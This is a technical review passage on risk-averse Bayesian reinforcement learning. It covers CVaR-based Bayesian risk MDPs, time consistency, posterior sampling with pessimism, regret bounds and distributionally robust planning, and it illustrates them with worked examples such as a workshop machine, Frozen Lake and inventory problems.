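Using CVaR changes the decision for the workshop machine. After ten fast runs the counts were (7, 4, 2), and certainty equivalence chose to run fast. Running slowly from the start is worth 400. One fast run today, followed by slow running for ever, is worth about 401 when averaged over the posterior. In the worst fifth of the posterior, however, the chance of a breakdown averages about 0.3, twice the posterior mean, and the value of the fast run drops to about 398. An agent using CVaR with a tail share of 0.2 therefore runs the machine slowly. If someone else kept running the machine fast and the records reached 24 good outcomes, 12 worn and 4 broken, the same calculation would value the fast run at slightly more than 400, and the cautious agent would switch to running fast.

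### Risk at every step

The Bayesian risk MDP builds this caution into the Bellman equation. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, introduced it for problems with a fixed number of steps, and Wang and Zhou use a version that runs for ever:

V(s) = maxₐ ρ [ Σ p(s′) ( r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ) ].

Here p is a set of transition probabilities drawn from the posterior for state s and action a. The sum averages over the random transitions within one model. The risk measure ρ, which can be VaR or CVaR, then acts on the distribution of these averages across models. The agent is therefore cautious about uncertainty in the model but not about randomness in the transitions. If it knew the true probabilities exactly, ρ would have no effect.

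With CVaR, the agent in effect solves an ordinary Markov decision process with transition probabilities shifted towards bad outcomes. This is because the equation's inner sum is linear in the probabilities, so averaging it over the worst models gives the same result as computing it with those models' average probabilities. For the machine after ten runs, the agent plans as if the chance of a breakdown on a fast run were about 0.3.

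Lin and colleagues include the posterior in the state, as in the Bayes-adaptive problem, so their plan accounts for what the agent will learn from future data. Wang and Zhou's plan leaves out this learning because they hold the posterior fixed within a stage.

### Time consistency

Both versions apply the risk measure again at every step, which is known as nested risk. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) instead applies CVaR once, to the total reward, so that it covers both model uncertainty and chance.

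An agent that uses total risk to choose a plan may later reject that plan. Suppose four models, A to D, are equally likely, and the tail share is 0.5. The first step gives no reward but reveals whether the true model is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D. Under A or B, the agent will collect 20 whatever it does. Under C or D, it must choose between a safe action worth 4 and a risky one worth 0 under C and 10 under D.

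| Plan | A | B | C | D | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action if C or D | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Safe action if C or D | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At the start, the agent prefers the risky plan. If it then learns that the true model is C or D, the possible rewards from the risky action are 0 and 10. The worse half of these outcomes is 0, so the agent now prefers the safe reward of 4 and drops its plan, even though it had foreseen exactly this situation and the rewards have not changed.

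A policy is time consistent if it remains optimal at every later step, given what the agent has observed by then. Nested risk achieves this by working backwards. It first settles the choice under C or D, where the safe action is better (4 compared with 0), and then values the first step on that basis. But the agent then ends up with the plan whose total has the lower CVaR and the lower average (12 compared with 12.5).

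Time consistency also depends on how the agent measures risk later on. If it averaged over C and D after the first step, the risky action would be worth 5 and the agent would keep to its original plan. Shapiro and Li generalise this point. If no other policy is uniformly better than a given policy, they construct later risk measures under which that policy is time consistent. Nested CVaR is therefore not the only way to obtain time consistency.

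Nested risk also has the practical advantage of yielding a Bellman equation. Lin and colleagues note that total risk breaks down into steps this way only for the average and the worst case. Planners can still optimise total CVaR, but *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that the best policy then depends on more than the current state, so algorithms have to add the extra information to the state.

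### How caution compounds

The main objection to nested risk is that caution accumulates. With a tail share of 0.1 at each of two steps, an outcome with a probability of 0.01 can determine the entire value. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives an example in which a policy that optimizes nested CVaR accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a tiny chance of losing 5. In *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011), Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian report that managers they spoke to worried about such excessive caution. The nested value is also hard to interpret, because the tail share at each step isn't directly related to the risk of the total.

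In the Bayesian risk MDP, pessimism about the model accumulates because the agent plans for the worst tail of each state-action pair's posterior separately. If the posteriors for ten pairs are independent and the tail share is 0.2, the probability that all ten models lie in their worst fifths is about one in ten million, yet the agent plans as if they did. Wang and Zhou's version also treats the model as if it were redrawn at every step, although the true probabilities never change.

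Lin and colleagues compare nested CVaR with a calculation that applies CVaR only at the first step and averages over the later ones. In a three-stage problem, the nested calculation assigns any plan at least as high a cost as the other calculation does. They take this as a benefit of nesting, saying that the other method leads to higher expected costs. That does not follow, because the inequality compares two ways of scoring the same plan, not the actual costs of the plans each method would choose. The inequality also does not carry over to every form of total risk. Iancu and colleagues point out that applying a risk measure repeatedly can give a lower assessment of risk than applying it once.

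### What a cautious plan gains from future data

Lin and colleagues test their version on two planning problems. In the first, a gambler plays six rounds and may bet up to 5 units in each. A win pays twice the bet, a loss costs the bet, and the gambler knows only the results of ten past rounds. The true chance of winning is 0.45, above the break-even chance of one third, so betting 5 units every round gains 10.5 units on average over the six rounds. The second problem is managing an inventory over six periods, given ten past demands, when the true mean demand is 12. The researchers repeated each test with 100 different data sets and calculated how well each policy would do in the true environment.

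| Method | Betting: mean gain | Variance | Inventory: mean cost | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian risk MDP, tail share 0.6 | 8.82 | 9.92 | 81.63 | 5.15 |
| Bayesian risk MDP, worst case | 2.38 | 7.02 | 83.25 | 3.46 |
| Single best estimate | 6.30 | 26.46 | 84.44 | 54.17 |
| Robust plan with an ambiguity set | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.77 | 0.00 |

The moderately cautious method did best on average in both problems, and its results varied much less than those of the method that used the single best estimate. Caution explains only part of this. In 40 of the 100 betting data sets, the estimated chance of winning was below one third, so the agent that relied on this estimate never bet and never revised it. The Bayesian agent also began by not betting in those cases, but it updated its posterior after each round and later started to bet. The single-estimate agent could have recovered too if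 it had re-solved its problem after each round, as in the warehouse, but the researchers did not test this. With 100 past rounds instead of ten, the single-estimate agent gained slightly more, 9.45 compared with 9.26.

Planning with the posterior in the state is also slow. In the inventory problem, the exact calculation took about 49 minutes, while the single estimate took under 3 seconds. A faster approximation took under 4 minutes, but its mean cost rose to 83.55.

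### The algorithm

Wang and Zhou build their method on Q-learning. A Q-function gives each state-action pair a value Q(s, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Ordinary Q-learning is model-free and adjusts these values directly from experienced transitions. Wang and Zhou's learner adjusts them using models drawn from the posterior, so the method is model-based despite the name.

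At the start of each stage, the learner receives a batch of field observations and adds them to its Dirichlet counts. Each observation records a state, an action and the next state. The learner doesn't need to know why the behaviour policy chose an action, as long as the next state depends only on the recorded state and action. If the operators acted on information missing from the records, as the manager who stocked more on busy days did, the counts could give misleading estimates of the transition probabilities.

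The learner then makes a set number of passes over all the pairs. For each pair, it

1. draws N sets of transition probabilities from the posterior,
2. calculates the value of the action under each one, using the current Q-function for the future,
3. sorts the results and averages the lowest share α of them for CVaR, or takes the highest value in that share for VaR, and
4. moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards this number.

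With the five draws above and a tail share of 0.4, the CVaR estimate is 3. If Q(s, a) is currently 5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8.

Each new stage starts from the previous stage's Q-function, so the learner doesn't fully re-solve the problem after each batch, and its policy can fail to reflect its latest posterior. The policy can change after any pass, but this doesn't affect the actions taken in the environment, because the behaviour policy still chooses them.

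Estimating a tail from a few draws introduces bias. Suppose the posterior spreads an action's value evenly between 0 and 1. The true CVaR with a tail share of 0.2 is 0.1, but the lowest two of ten draws average 0.136 over many repetitions, so the learner is less cautious than intended. With 100 draws, the lowest 20 average 0.104. Convergence proofs for Q-learning usually require unbiased estimates, which are hard to obtain for CVaR.

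Wang and Zhou solve this problem by varying N. If a stage brings no new data on a pair, N rises by one for that pair. Otherwise it falls by one, down to a set minimum. Pairs with plenty of data need few draws because their posteriors are narrow, which makes the draws similar. For neglected pairs, N grows without limit. The bias disappears in both cases, and the learner concentrates its computation on pairs with wide posteriors.

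### An error bound that gives only a rate

Wang and Zhou bound the difference between the cautious value function and the true optimal one. With flat priors and either risk measure, the largest difference over all states is at most

O^(−1/3) × √(|S|/α) × 5|S|R/(1 − γ)²,

where O is the number of observations of the least observed pair, |S| is the number of states and R is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − O^(−1/3) × √(|S|/α).

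A problem might have 11 states, rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9, a tail share of 0.2 and 1,000 observations of every pair. The first factor is then 0.1, the second is about 7.4 and the third is 5,500, so the bound is about 4,080. But every policy in this problem is worth between −10 and 10, so the difference cannot exceed 20. The bound would fall below 20 only after about 8.5 billion observations of every pair. The stated probability is also only 26 per cent, although the proof supports 98 per cent for a fixed policy.

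The bound on the difference shrinks with the inverse cube root of the number of observations, so eight times the data halves it. The agent becomes less cautious as it learns, even if the tail share stays fixed. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, improve the rate to the inverse square root for a fixed policy whose actions keep appearing in the data. They also show that the cautious value is too low on average, by an amount that grows with the degree of caution.

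### What the learner concludes about actions the data never cover

Even with an unlimited stream of data, whether the learner finds the true optimal policy depends on the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy stops using an action in some state, the posterior for that state-action pair stops changing, and more computation will not reveal anything further about it.

Wang and Zhou therefore define a different target, the data-conditional optimum. For each pair that appears infinitely often in the data, they use the true transition probabilities. For every other pair, they use the posterior after its last observation, or the prior if the pair never appears. The data-conditional optimum is the solution of the Bayesian risk MDP with this mixture, so it can differ between data streams.

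They prove that the learner's Q-function converges to this target with probability one. The learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The proof combines the results that the optimal Q-function for the current posterior approaches the target as data accumulate and that the bias of the sampled estimates vanishes. If every state-action pair appears infinitely often, the target is the true optimal Q-function. The theorem gives no convergence rate.

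Suppose the workshop machine's regular operator always runs it slowly. The learner's counts for fast runs then stay at (1, 1, 1). In the worst fifth of this flat prior, the chance of a breakdown averages 0.7, so the learner recommends running slowly. It converges to a value of 400, although the best policy is worth 574. The recommendation is wrong even though the theorem holds. It would be just as wrong if the operator had first made the ten fast runs from the earlier example and then run the machine only slowly.

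A cautious learner could still recommend an untested action if the known alternatives were so poor that the action looked better even in the worst fifth of its prior. How the learner treats gaps in the data therefore depends on the choice of prior and tail share. Wang and Zhou's later paper considers an agent that collects its own data. It points out that the 2023 method needs an exploratory behaviour policy to reach the true optimum, and that such exploration can make regret grow in proportion to time.

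### Tests with coins and inventory

Wang and Zhou compared their method, using either VaR or CVaR, with three others. One averaged over the posterior and so ignored risk. The other two planned for the worst model in an ambiguity set. One of these defined the set by Kullback–Leibler divergence and the other by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another.

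In the first test, the player tosses ten coins, each with a 0.4 chance of heads, and guesses whether the next toss will show more heads or fewer. A correct guess wins 1, and a wrong guess or a tie loses 1. The player may also pass. Someone who knew the chance of heads would guess "more" after three heads or fewer and "fewer" after five or more. After exactly four heads, neither guess wins more than 38 per cent of the time, so passing is best. The learner started with ten observations and then received one per stage, making one sweep over the Q-function each time. The tests used tail shares of 0.2 and 0.4.

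The second test was an inventory with room for ten units. Each unit sold earned 5, ordering a unit cost 1, storing one cost 1 and losing a sale cost 2. The learner began with 20 observations and received five more in each of 60 stages, 320 in all. The records included lost sales. The algorithm as published keeps separate counts for each pair of state and action. This problem has 176 pairs, so 320 observations average fewer than two per pair. The warehouse agent in the previous section, by contrast, could use every observed demand for every decision.

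As data accumulated in both tests, the two Bayesian risk methods earned more on average than the robust ones, and their results varied less. The method that ignored risk earned even more on average, but its results varied more.

The Bayesian methods outperformed the robust ones because they updated their posteriors while the robust methods kept fixed ambiguity sets, as Wang and Zhou acknowledge. In the coin game, guessing "more" after three heads wins 62 per cent of the time, for an average gain of 0.24. The test used a divergence radius of 0.1, and even a set of this size centred on the exact distribution contains models in which the guess wins only about 40 per cent of the time. A player preparing for the worst on the next toss would therefore pass, however much data had arrived. After 1,000 observations of this situation, by contrast, the worst fifth of the posterior would give a winning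 chance of about 60 per cent. The experiment shows the benefit of learning, but it doesn't show that CVaR beats a robust method whose set shrinks with the data.

### When demand shifts after training

In another inventory test, every method learned from the same 30 past observations instead of a stream of data, and the researchers then evaluated the policies under different levels of mean demand. In the less favourable environments, the Bayesian risk methods earned more than the method that ignored risk but less than the robust ones. In the other environments, they earned more than the robust methods. The paper describes the conditions inconsistently, listing mean demands from 3 to 5 but describing the unfavourable cases as those below 3.

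This ranking fits how the methods work. The posterior describes how uncertain the agent is about the environment that produced its data. With only 30 observations, the posterior is wide, and its lower tail may include models that resemble a fall in demand. As more data arrive from the old environment, the posterior narrows and this accidental protection disappears, even if demand is just as likely to shift as before. A fixed ambiguity set keeps its protection, which is an argument for robust planning when deployment may differ from training.

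## Crossing a slippery grid: caution and exploration

In the previous section, a separate policy collected the data, so the learner could be as cautious as it liked without losing any. An agent that collects its own data does lose some by being cautious, because it learns nothing more about the actions it avoids.

Wang and Zhou study this conflict in their 2025 paper with a version of Frozen Lake, a standard test game. A player crosses a grid of 16 icy squares from the top left corner to a goal at the bottom right. The player moves in the intended direction half the time and slips to each side a quarter of the time. Four squares are holes. A player in a hole can try to leave at every step and succeeds with a fixed escape probability. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, after which the player restarts on one of the 11 ordinary squares, chosen at random. The discount factor is 0.8.

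The player knows the layout but none of the probabilities. Every move on open ice provides data about slipping, but only a player who has fallen into a hole can learn how hard it is to get out. Write p for the escape probability, v for the value of the square the player is trying to reach from the hole, and h for the value of being in the hole. If the move itself earns no reward,

h = 0.8 [ pv + (1 − p)h ].

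With p = 0.1 the hole is worth 29 per cent of v, and with p = 0.8 it is worth 76 per cent. A player who could always leave at the first attempt would get 80 per cent. Holes therefore greatly reduce the player's return in the lake with p = 0.1 and hardly matter in the lake with p = 0.8, but a player who never falls in cannot tell which lake this is.

### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling is a simple way to make an agent explore. At the start of each stage, the agent updates its posterior, draws one complete model from it, and computes the best policy for that model, which it follows until the stage ends. Strens proposed the method in 2000, according to *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016). An unfamiliar action has a wide posterior, so some draws make it look good, and the agent tries it in those stages. As data accumulate, the draws become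 more alike and the agent explores less.

In the workshop, an agent using certainty equivalence with the flat prior (1, 1, 1) never ran the machine fast. Running fast is the better choice in about 33% of draws from that prior, so an agent using posterior sampling would try it within a few stages. Posterior sampling also helps the agent that gave up running fast after an unlucky breakdown, because with its counts at (7, 4, 3), running fast is still the better choice in about half of all draws.

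*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) proved one of the first regret bounds for a method that does not rely on optimism about unfamiliar actions. The expected regret after T steps is at most of order τS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, where τ is the length of a stage, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The 2016 paper reduced S to √S, which makes the bound four times smaller for a problem with 16 states.

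The proofs start from a lemma stated in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016). If the prior is correct, then given the data so far, the true model and the drawn model have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable value is the same in both on average. The expected regret therefore equals the average difference between what the agent's policy would earn in the drawn model and what it earns in the true one. This difference involves the policy the agent follows rather than the unknown optimal policy, and by following its policy the agent collects the data that reduce the difference.

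This argument averages over the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the agent may still learn slowly in particular environments, and that later variants add optimism to get worst-case bounds.

### Taking the worst of several draws

Wang and Zhou make posterior sampling cautious by drawing several models at the start of each stage and valuing each action by CVaR across the draws. Their 2023 method values actions the same way, but here the agent solves for a complete policy before acting. It follows this policy for 10 steps, then updates the posterior and draws new models.

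The number of draws is one divided by the tail share, rounded up. (The paper's "risk level" is one minus the tail share.) With this many draws, CVaR in all the grid experiments is the lowest of the computed values. An agent with a tail share of 0.5 uses the lower of two values, and one with a tail share of 0.01 uses the lowest of a hundred. A tail share of 1 gives ordinary posterior sampling.

In the workshop, the agent explores less when it takes more draws. Only the fast run has unknown probabilities, so the agent runs fast only if that is the better choice under every draw. Starting from the flat prior, this happens in about one stage in three with one draw, one in nine with two, one in 260 with five and one in 66,000 with ten. The posterior stays the same until the agent runs fast.

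Extra draws make the agent more pessimistic and more predictable, and both changes reduce exploration. If the posterior for an action's value is normal, the lower of two draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and it varies from stage to stage with a standard deviation 0.83 times the posterior's. For the lowest of a hundred draws, these figures are 2.51 and 0.43.

### How far the cautious value falls below the true one

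Wang and Zhou also calculate the size of the pessimism when the agent computes CVaR exactly and has plenty of data. Take a fixed policy with true value V and cautious value V_c, and let N be the total number of observed transitions. As N grows,

√N (I − γP)(V_c − V) approaches a normal distribution with mean γλ and standard deviation γσ,

where P is the matrix of true transition probabilities under the policy, I is the identity matrix, and each state s has its own σ(s) and λ(s). The quantity σ(s)/√N is a standard error. It equals the standard deviation of the next state's value divided by the square root of the number of visits to s. The mean depends on the tail share t through

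λ(s) = −σ(s) × φ(z)/t,

where φ is the standard normal density and z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability t. The factor φ(z)/t is about 0.80 for a tail share of 0.5, 1.40 for 0.2, 1.75 for 0.1 and 2.67 for 0.01. In a single step, then, the cautious agent undervalues the future by this many standard errors on average, and the matrix adds up the effect over all later steps.

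In equation (7), the paper rewrites this result with a minus sign in front of λ. Since λ is already negative, the extra minus sign would make the cautious value too high, which contradicts the theorem and the meaning of CVaR. The sign in the theorem is correct. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) derives a similar expansion for VaR with consistent signs.

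For the workshop machine, always running fast is worth 574. After 1,000 fast runs, the cautious value would be about 14 too low on average with a tail share of 0.5, and about 30 too low with 0.1. Four times as many runs would halve both figures. Individual data sets vary, and with a tail share of 0.5 an agent still overvalues running fast in about 21 per cent of them, because lucky observations outweigh its caution. With 0.1 this happens in about 4 per cent.

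The theorem requires every state to keep a constant share of visits under the policy, so it does not cover an action the agent has stopped taking, whose standard error no longer shrinks. Wang and Zhou tested the result on the frozen lake with between 10,000 and a million transitions, all collected under the optimal policy. In 500 repetitions, the errors approached the predicted distribution as the data grew.

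Song and colleagues add a guarantee for small samples, which partly answers the objection that risk applied at every step is hard to interpret. Suppose a problem has 16 states, and the aim is to find a lower bound on a given policy's true value in each state, with 90 per cent posterior probability that all 16 bounds hold. Their proof provides such bounds if the agent uses VaR with a tail share of about 0.0066 at every step. With a tail share of 0.1, the same proof guarantees a probability of only 18.5 per cent.

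### Results on the frozen lake

Wang and Zhou ran the game with escape probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, repeating each test 500 times. They compared posterior sampling with four degrees of caution and measured regret against the true optimal policy.

| Tail share | Models drawn per stage | Lowest regret at escape probability | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 1 | – | 10 |
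| 0.5 | 2 | – | 13 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 | 253 |

Agents with tail shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 had lower regret than posterior sampling in all four lakes. The most cautious agent did best in the lake with the most dangerous holes, but it only slightly outperformed the agent with a tail share of 0.1, which needed about an eighth of the computing time.

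The pattern makes sense given what each agent believes before it first falls in. With a flat prior for the escape probability, the lowest of n draws averages 1/(n + 1), so an agent that draws ten models starts by planning with an escape probability of about 0.09. This is nearly right in the most dangerous lake but much too low in the safest, where the agent takes long detours around holes that it could leave almost at once. Falling in would correct the estimate, but a cautious agent falls in only when it slips.

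Choosing the right tail share thus requires some idea of the escape probability, which the agent is supposed to learn. The right share also depends on the length of the run. Wang and Zhou report that very strong caution can lead to high regret in the long run but can help at the beginning, even where holes are harmless, because it keeps the agent away from actions that might be much worse than the alternatives.

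They found the same reversal in a contextual bandit, where the agent sees a description of the current situation and picks one of ten options, and its choice doesn't affect which situation comes next. With tail shares of 0.5 and 0.2, the cautious agent had lower regret than posterior sampling. With a tail share of 0.1, it had the lowest regret of all after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000.

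Since a smaller tail share also means more draws, these experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from pessimism and how much from acting less randomly. An agent that planned with the posterior mean would have helped to separate the two, but Wang and Zhou did not include one. A later experiment by Song and colleagues comes close to including one. Their lake has an escape probability of 0.2 and a risky shortcut that drops the player into a hole 70 or 90 per cent of the time. They tested agents that use VaR, estimated from posterior samples, with a fixed tail share. With a tail share of 0.5, such an agent is roughly neutral about model uncertainty and does not explore on purpose.

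Even this neutral agent had lower regret than posterior sampling, which kept drawing models that made the shortcut look good, so reducing randomness helped by itself. Moderate pessimism also helped, as a tail share of 0.3 generally reduced regret further, but a share of 0.1 could raise it again.

### Which algorithms the regret bounds cover

Wang and Zhou prove regret bounds, but none of them applies to the algorithm they tested on the lake. Two standard parts of such proofs fail when CVaR is applied again at every step. It is no longer known whether the exact or the sampled cautious value is larger, and the regret can no longer be written as a sum of one-step errors.

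Their bound for Markov decision processes covers a different algorithm, which adds an exploration bonus to each action's cautious value. The algorithm starts every value at the maximum, 1/(1 − γ), and only lowers it from there. After each step, it updates all the values once instead of solving the model fully. With high probability, its regret grows in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors.

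The agent with the proven bound is optimistic in practice, despite its tail share, because the bonus is much larger than the pessimism from CVaR. For a problem with the lake's 16 states, four actions and discount factor, a tail share of 0.1, a run of 10,000 steps and 95 per cent confidence, the bonus is about 650/√(n + 1) after n visits to a state-action pair. No policy in this problem can be worth more than 5. The bonus alone exceeds 5 until a pair has had about 17,000 visits, so the agent would not revise any value during the run. The pessimism from CVaR also shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, but by the theorem above it is at most about 3.5/√n per step.

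For bandits, the bound on ordinary regret holds only if the agent draws from a distribution much wider than its posterior. In the experiment, drawing from the wider distribution led to far higher regret than the unmodified method. The bound also contains a factor of about 7,000 for a tail share of 0.5 and about 10¹⁴ for 0.1, so it shows that regret grows more slowly than time but is too large to be a useful estimate of the regret.

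### Regret by the agent's own standard

The other bandit bound is on what Wang and Zhou call Bayesian risk regret. This compares the agent's policy with the policy that has the highest cautious value under the agent's current posterior, rather than with the true optimum, and measures the difference in cautious values. Wang and Zhou prove that this regret grows no faster than √T × ln T for tail shares of 0.5 or less, assuming that a truncated normal distribution can be used in place of the true posterior.

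An agent can score perfectly on this measure without learning anything. Suppose the workshop operator starts with the flat prior, computes CVaR exactly and always runs the machine slowly. This is the best policy by the operator's own cautious standard, so the Bayesian risk regret is zero every day, while the ordinary regret grows by about 1.7 a day. The measure reflects how well an agent pursues its cautious objective, for example how much it loses by using a few draws instead of exact CVaR, but not whether its beliefs are accurate. In the bandit experiment, the cautious method beat posterior sampling on this measure at every tail share. Wang and Zhou say this is to be expected, since only the cautious method is designed for that objective.

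One can also apply CVaR to the regret itself. In *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026) average the regret over the worst share of outcomes, which depend on both the randomness within a run and the environment drawn from a prior. They study how low the best algorithm can keep this average under the least favourable prior.

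Their hardest case has three states. The first action of each episode is about equally likely to lead to a good or a bad state, and the agent stays there until the episode ends. One action has slightly better odds than the rest, and the agent has to find out which. With four actions and 1,000 episodes of ten steps, their lower limit on regret is about 111 in the worst tenth of outcomes and 208 in the worst hundredth. The highest possible total reward is 9,000.

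The matching upper bound comes from an optimistic algorithm that uses no prior and adds bonuses for unfamiliar actions. An agent meant to avoid very high regret has good reason to explore, because overlooking a good action for the whole run is one way to incur it. Caution about regret can therefore require the opposite behaviour from caution about value. For a problem of this size, however, the upper bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the agent has played more than a billion episodes, so it too gives only a rate.

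### Caution that fades

If caution helps early and hurts later, an agent could reduce it over time. With a fixed tail share, caution decreases only for actions the agent keeps taking, so Song and colleagues change the tail share. They use VaR because it can express optimism as well as pessimism. With a tail share of 0.1, the agent values an action at the 10th percentile of its posterior, and with 0.9, at the 90th.

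At stage k, the tail share for each state-action pair is

max { floor, 1 − δ × r × ln(2k)/√k },

where r is the number of visits to the pair divided by the average over all pairs, counting unvisited pairs as having one visit. The designer chooses δ and the floor. With δ = 1 and a floor of 0.2, a pair with an average number of visits stays at or near the floor for about the first 25 stages. It reaches the neutral value of 0.5 around stage 120 and 0.76 by stage 1,000. Neglected pairs become attractive sooner. If the average pair has had 16 visits by stage 200, the agent values an action it has never tried at about the 97th percentile.

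After each step, a stage ends with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a stage lasts 100 steps on average. This random length makes the expected undiscounted total of rewards in a stage equal to the expected discounted total over an endless run.

The regret bounds here hold for the algorithm as described, without a separate bonus, provided the agent solves each stage's problem almost exactly. Averaged over the prior, regret against the true optimum grows in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors. So does regret against the best policy under the posterior with the tail share held at the floor. A larger δ makes the agent more cautious at the beginning and raises the bound on regret against the true optimum.

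Song and colleagues compared this agent with posterior sampling and with agents using fixed tail shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They tested them on the lake with the shortcut and on RiverSwim, in which the agent can collect a tiny reward near its starting point or struggle along a chain of states towards a much larger one. In a chain of ten states, all three agents with fixed tail shares stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly in proportion to time. These included the neutral agent, so removing the pessimism would not have been enough. The agent with the changing tail share reached the far end and had lower regret than posterior sampling. It also did better than posterior sampling on the lake, where exploring is risky.

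The method assumes that the agent can eventually try everything without permanent harm. Falling into a hole on the lake delays the player, but the player always gets out. If an untested action could destroy the machine, valuing that action at the 97th percentile would be dangerous even late in the run. For this reason, Song and colleagues distinguish their work from research on safe exploration. They address losses that come from poor estimates, and treat dangers that remain after the agent knows the environment as a separate problem.

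### Caution about chance as well as the model

The cautious agents so far guard only against uncertainty about the model. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) adds a second layer of caution, against chance. An inner risk measure summarises the random outcomes of an action under each model, and an outer risk measure summarises those results across the posterior. Using the average for the inner measure and CVaR for the outer one gives the Bayesian risk MDP.

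The coin game from the previous section, now with a 0.6 chance of heads for each coin, shows what the inner layer does. After five heads, guessing "more" wins 63 per cent of the time and gains 0.27 on average, so a player who cares only about the average should guess. But in the worst half of outcomes, guessing loses 0.47 on average. A player whose inner measure is CVaR with a tail share of 0.5 therefore passes, even when it knows the chance of heads exactly.

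The algorithm repeatedly observes, updates and re-solves, starting each calculation from the previous stage's values. To explore, the agent picks a random action in a fraction ε of steps. If ε never falls below some positive level and every state can be reached from every other, the computed values converge to within a chosen tolerance of the correct ones. The amount of data that suffices grows with the inverse square of each tail share, so halving either share quadruples it.

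Random exploration of this kind reduces reward for as long as it continues. With ε = 0.1, the workshop operator would run the machine slowly on 5 per cent of the days when it was good, and lose about 0.06 a day indefinitely. On the lake, a random action is as likely to point towards a hole as away from it, because the outer risk measure affects only the plan.

Han and colleagues tested the method on the coin game and an inventory problem, with 2,000 steps in 20 stages and 50 repetitions. Replacing the average with CVaR in the outer layer did not noticeably change how fast the agent learned or its final policy. But when they moved the coin-game policies to environments with other chances of heads, the highest cost across these environments was lower with CVaR than with the average. When the chances ranged as widely as 0.3 to 0.9, all the methods they compared performed about equally badly.

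In the last test, an agent that has sold a one-year call option on a Chinese share index adjusts its holding of the index every month to limit its losses. The inner measure was the average throughout, so only the outer one added caution.

| Method | Loss, CSI 300 option | Loss, SSE 50 option |
|---|---|---|
| Outer CVaR | 401 | 190 |
| Outer average | 96 | 99 |
| Black–Scholes hedging | 455 | 253 |

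Both versions lost less than the standard Black–Scholes method, but the cautious one lost about four times as much as the neutral one on the first option and nearly twice as much on the second. Han and colleagues take the results as support for their approach, including its robustness. The figures are little evidence either way, because each comes from one option over one year, and the two years overlap almost completely. A hedge is meant to limit losses across many possible price paths, and one path is not enough to judge how much the losses would vary.

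## Planning for the worst case when deployment may differ from training

Suppose the workshop operator has watched 10,000 fast runs, of which 1,000 ended in a breakdown. The posterior for the chance of a breakdown has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of only 0.003, so even a very cautious Bayesian agent runs the machine fast. The company then copies this policy to a second workshop, where dust raises the chance of a breakdown to 0.3 and lowers the chance that the machine stays good to 0.4. Running fast is worth about 255 there, compared with 400 for running slowly, and the agent could not have predicted this change from the 10,000 runs.

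The survey *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even small changes to an environment can make a learned policy fail catastrophically. Robust planning prepares for such changes by choosing the policy with the best worst-case performance across a set of possible environments, called the ambiguity set. This set usually contains every model within a certain distance, called the radius, of a nominal model of the training environment.

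### The robust Bellman equation

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, present ORVIT, an algorithm that learns a robust policy purely by interacting with the training environment. Each episode lasts H steps, without discounting, and each step h has its own value function:

V_h(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + min_{p ∈ U(s, a)} Σ p(s′) V_{h+1}(s′) ].

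Here U(s, a) is the ambiguity set for action a in state s. The minimum is the only new part. It works as if an opponent, usually called nature, saw the agent's action and then picked the worst probabilities in the set. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a state worth 0, so it is worth 8 on average. If nature can move up to 0.1 of the probability between the two states, the action's worst-case value is 7, and the agent would prefer a certain 7.5.

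The worst case depends on how the set measures distance. ORVIT uses either Kullback–Leibler divergence or χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which squares the change in each probability, divides each square by the original probability and adds up the results. For χ², the worst average is the ordinary average minus the standard deviation times the square root of the radius, as long as this doesn't require a negative probability. The standard deviation in the example is 4, so a radius of 0.0625 gives 8 − 0.25 × 4 = 7.

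If an action's outcome is certain in training, its standard deviation is zero, so the worst case under χ² is that same outcome, however large the radius. The same holds for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under total variation, which is the amount of probability moved, the worst case can include states that the action never leads to in training.

Solving the equation step by step relies on an assumption called rectangularity, which means that the worst-case probabilities can be chosen separately for each state, action and step. In *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) credit Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui with proving in 2005 that the recursion works under this assumption.

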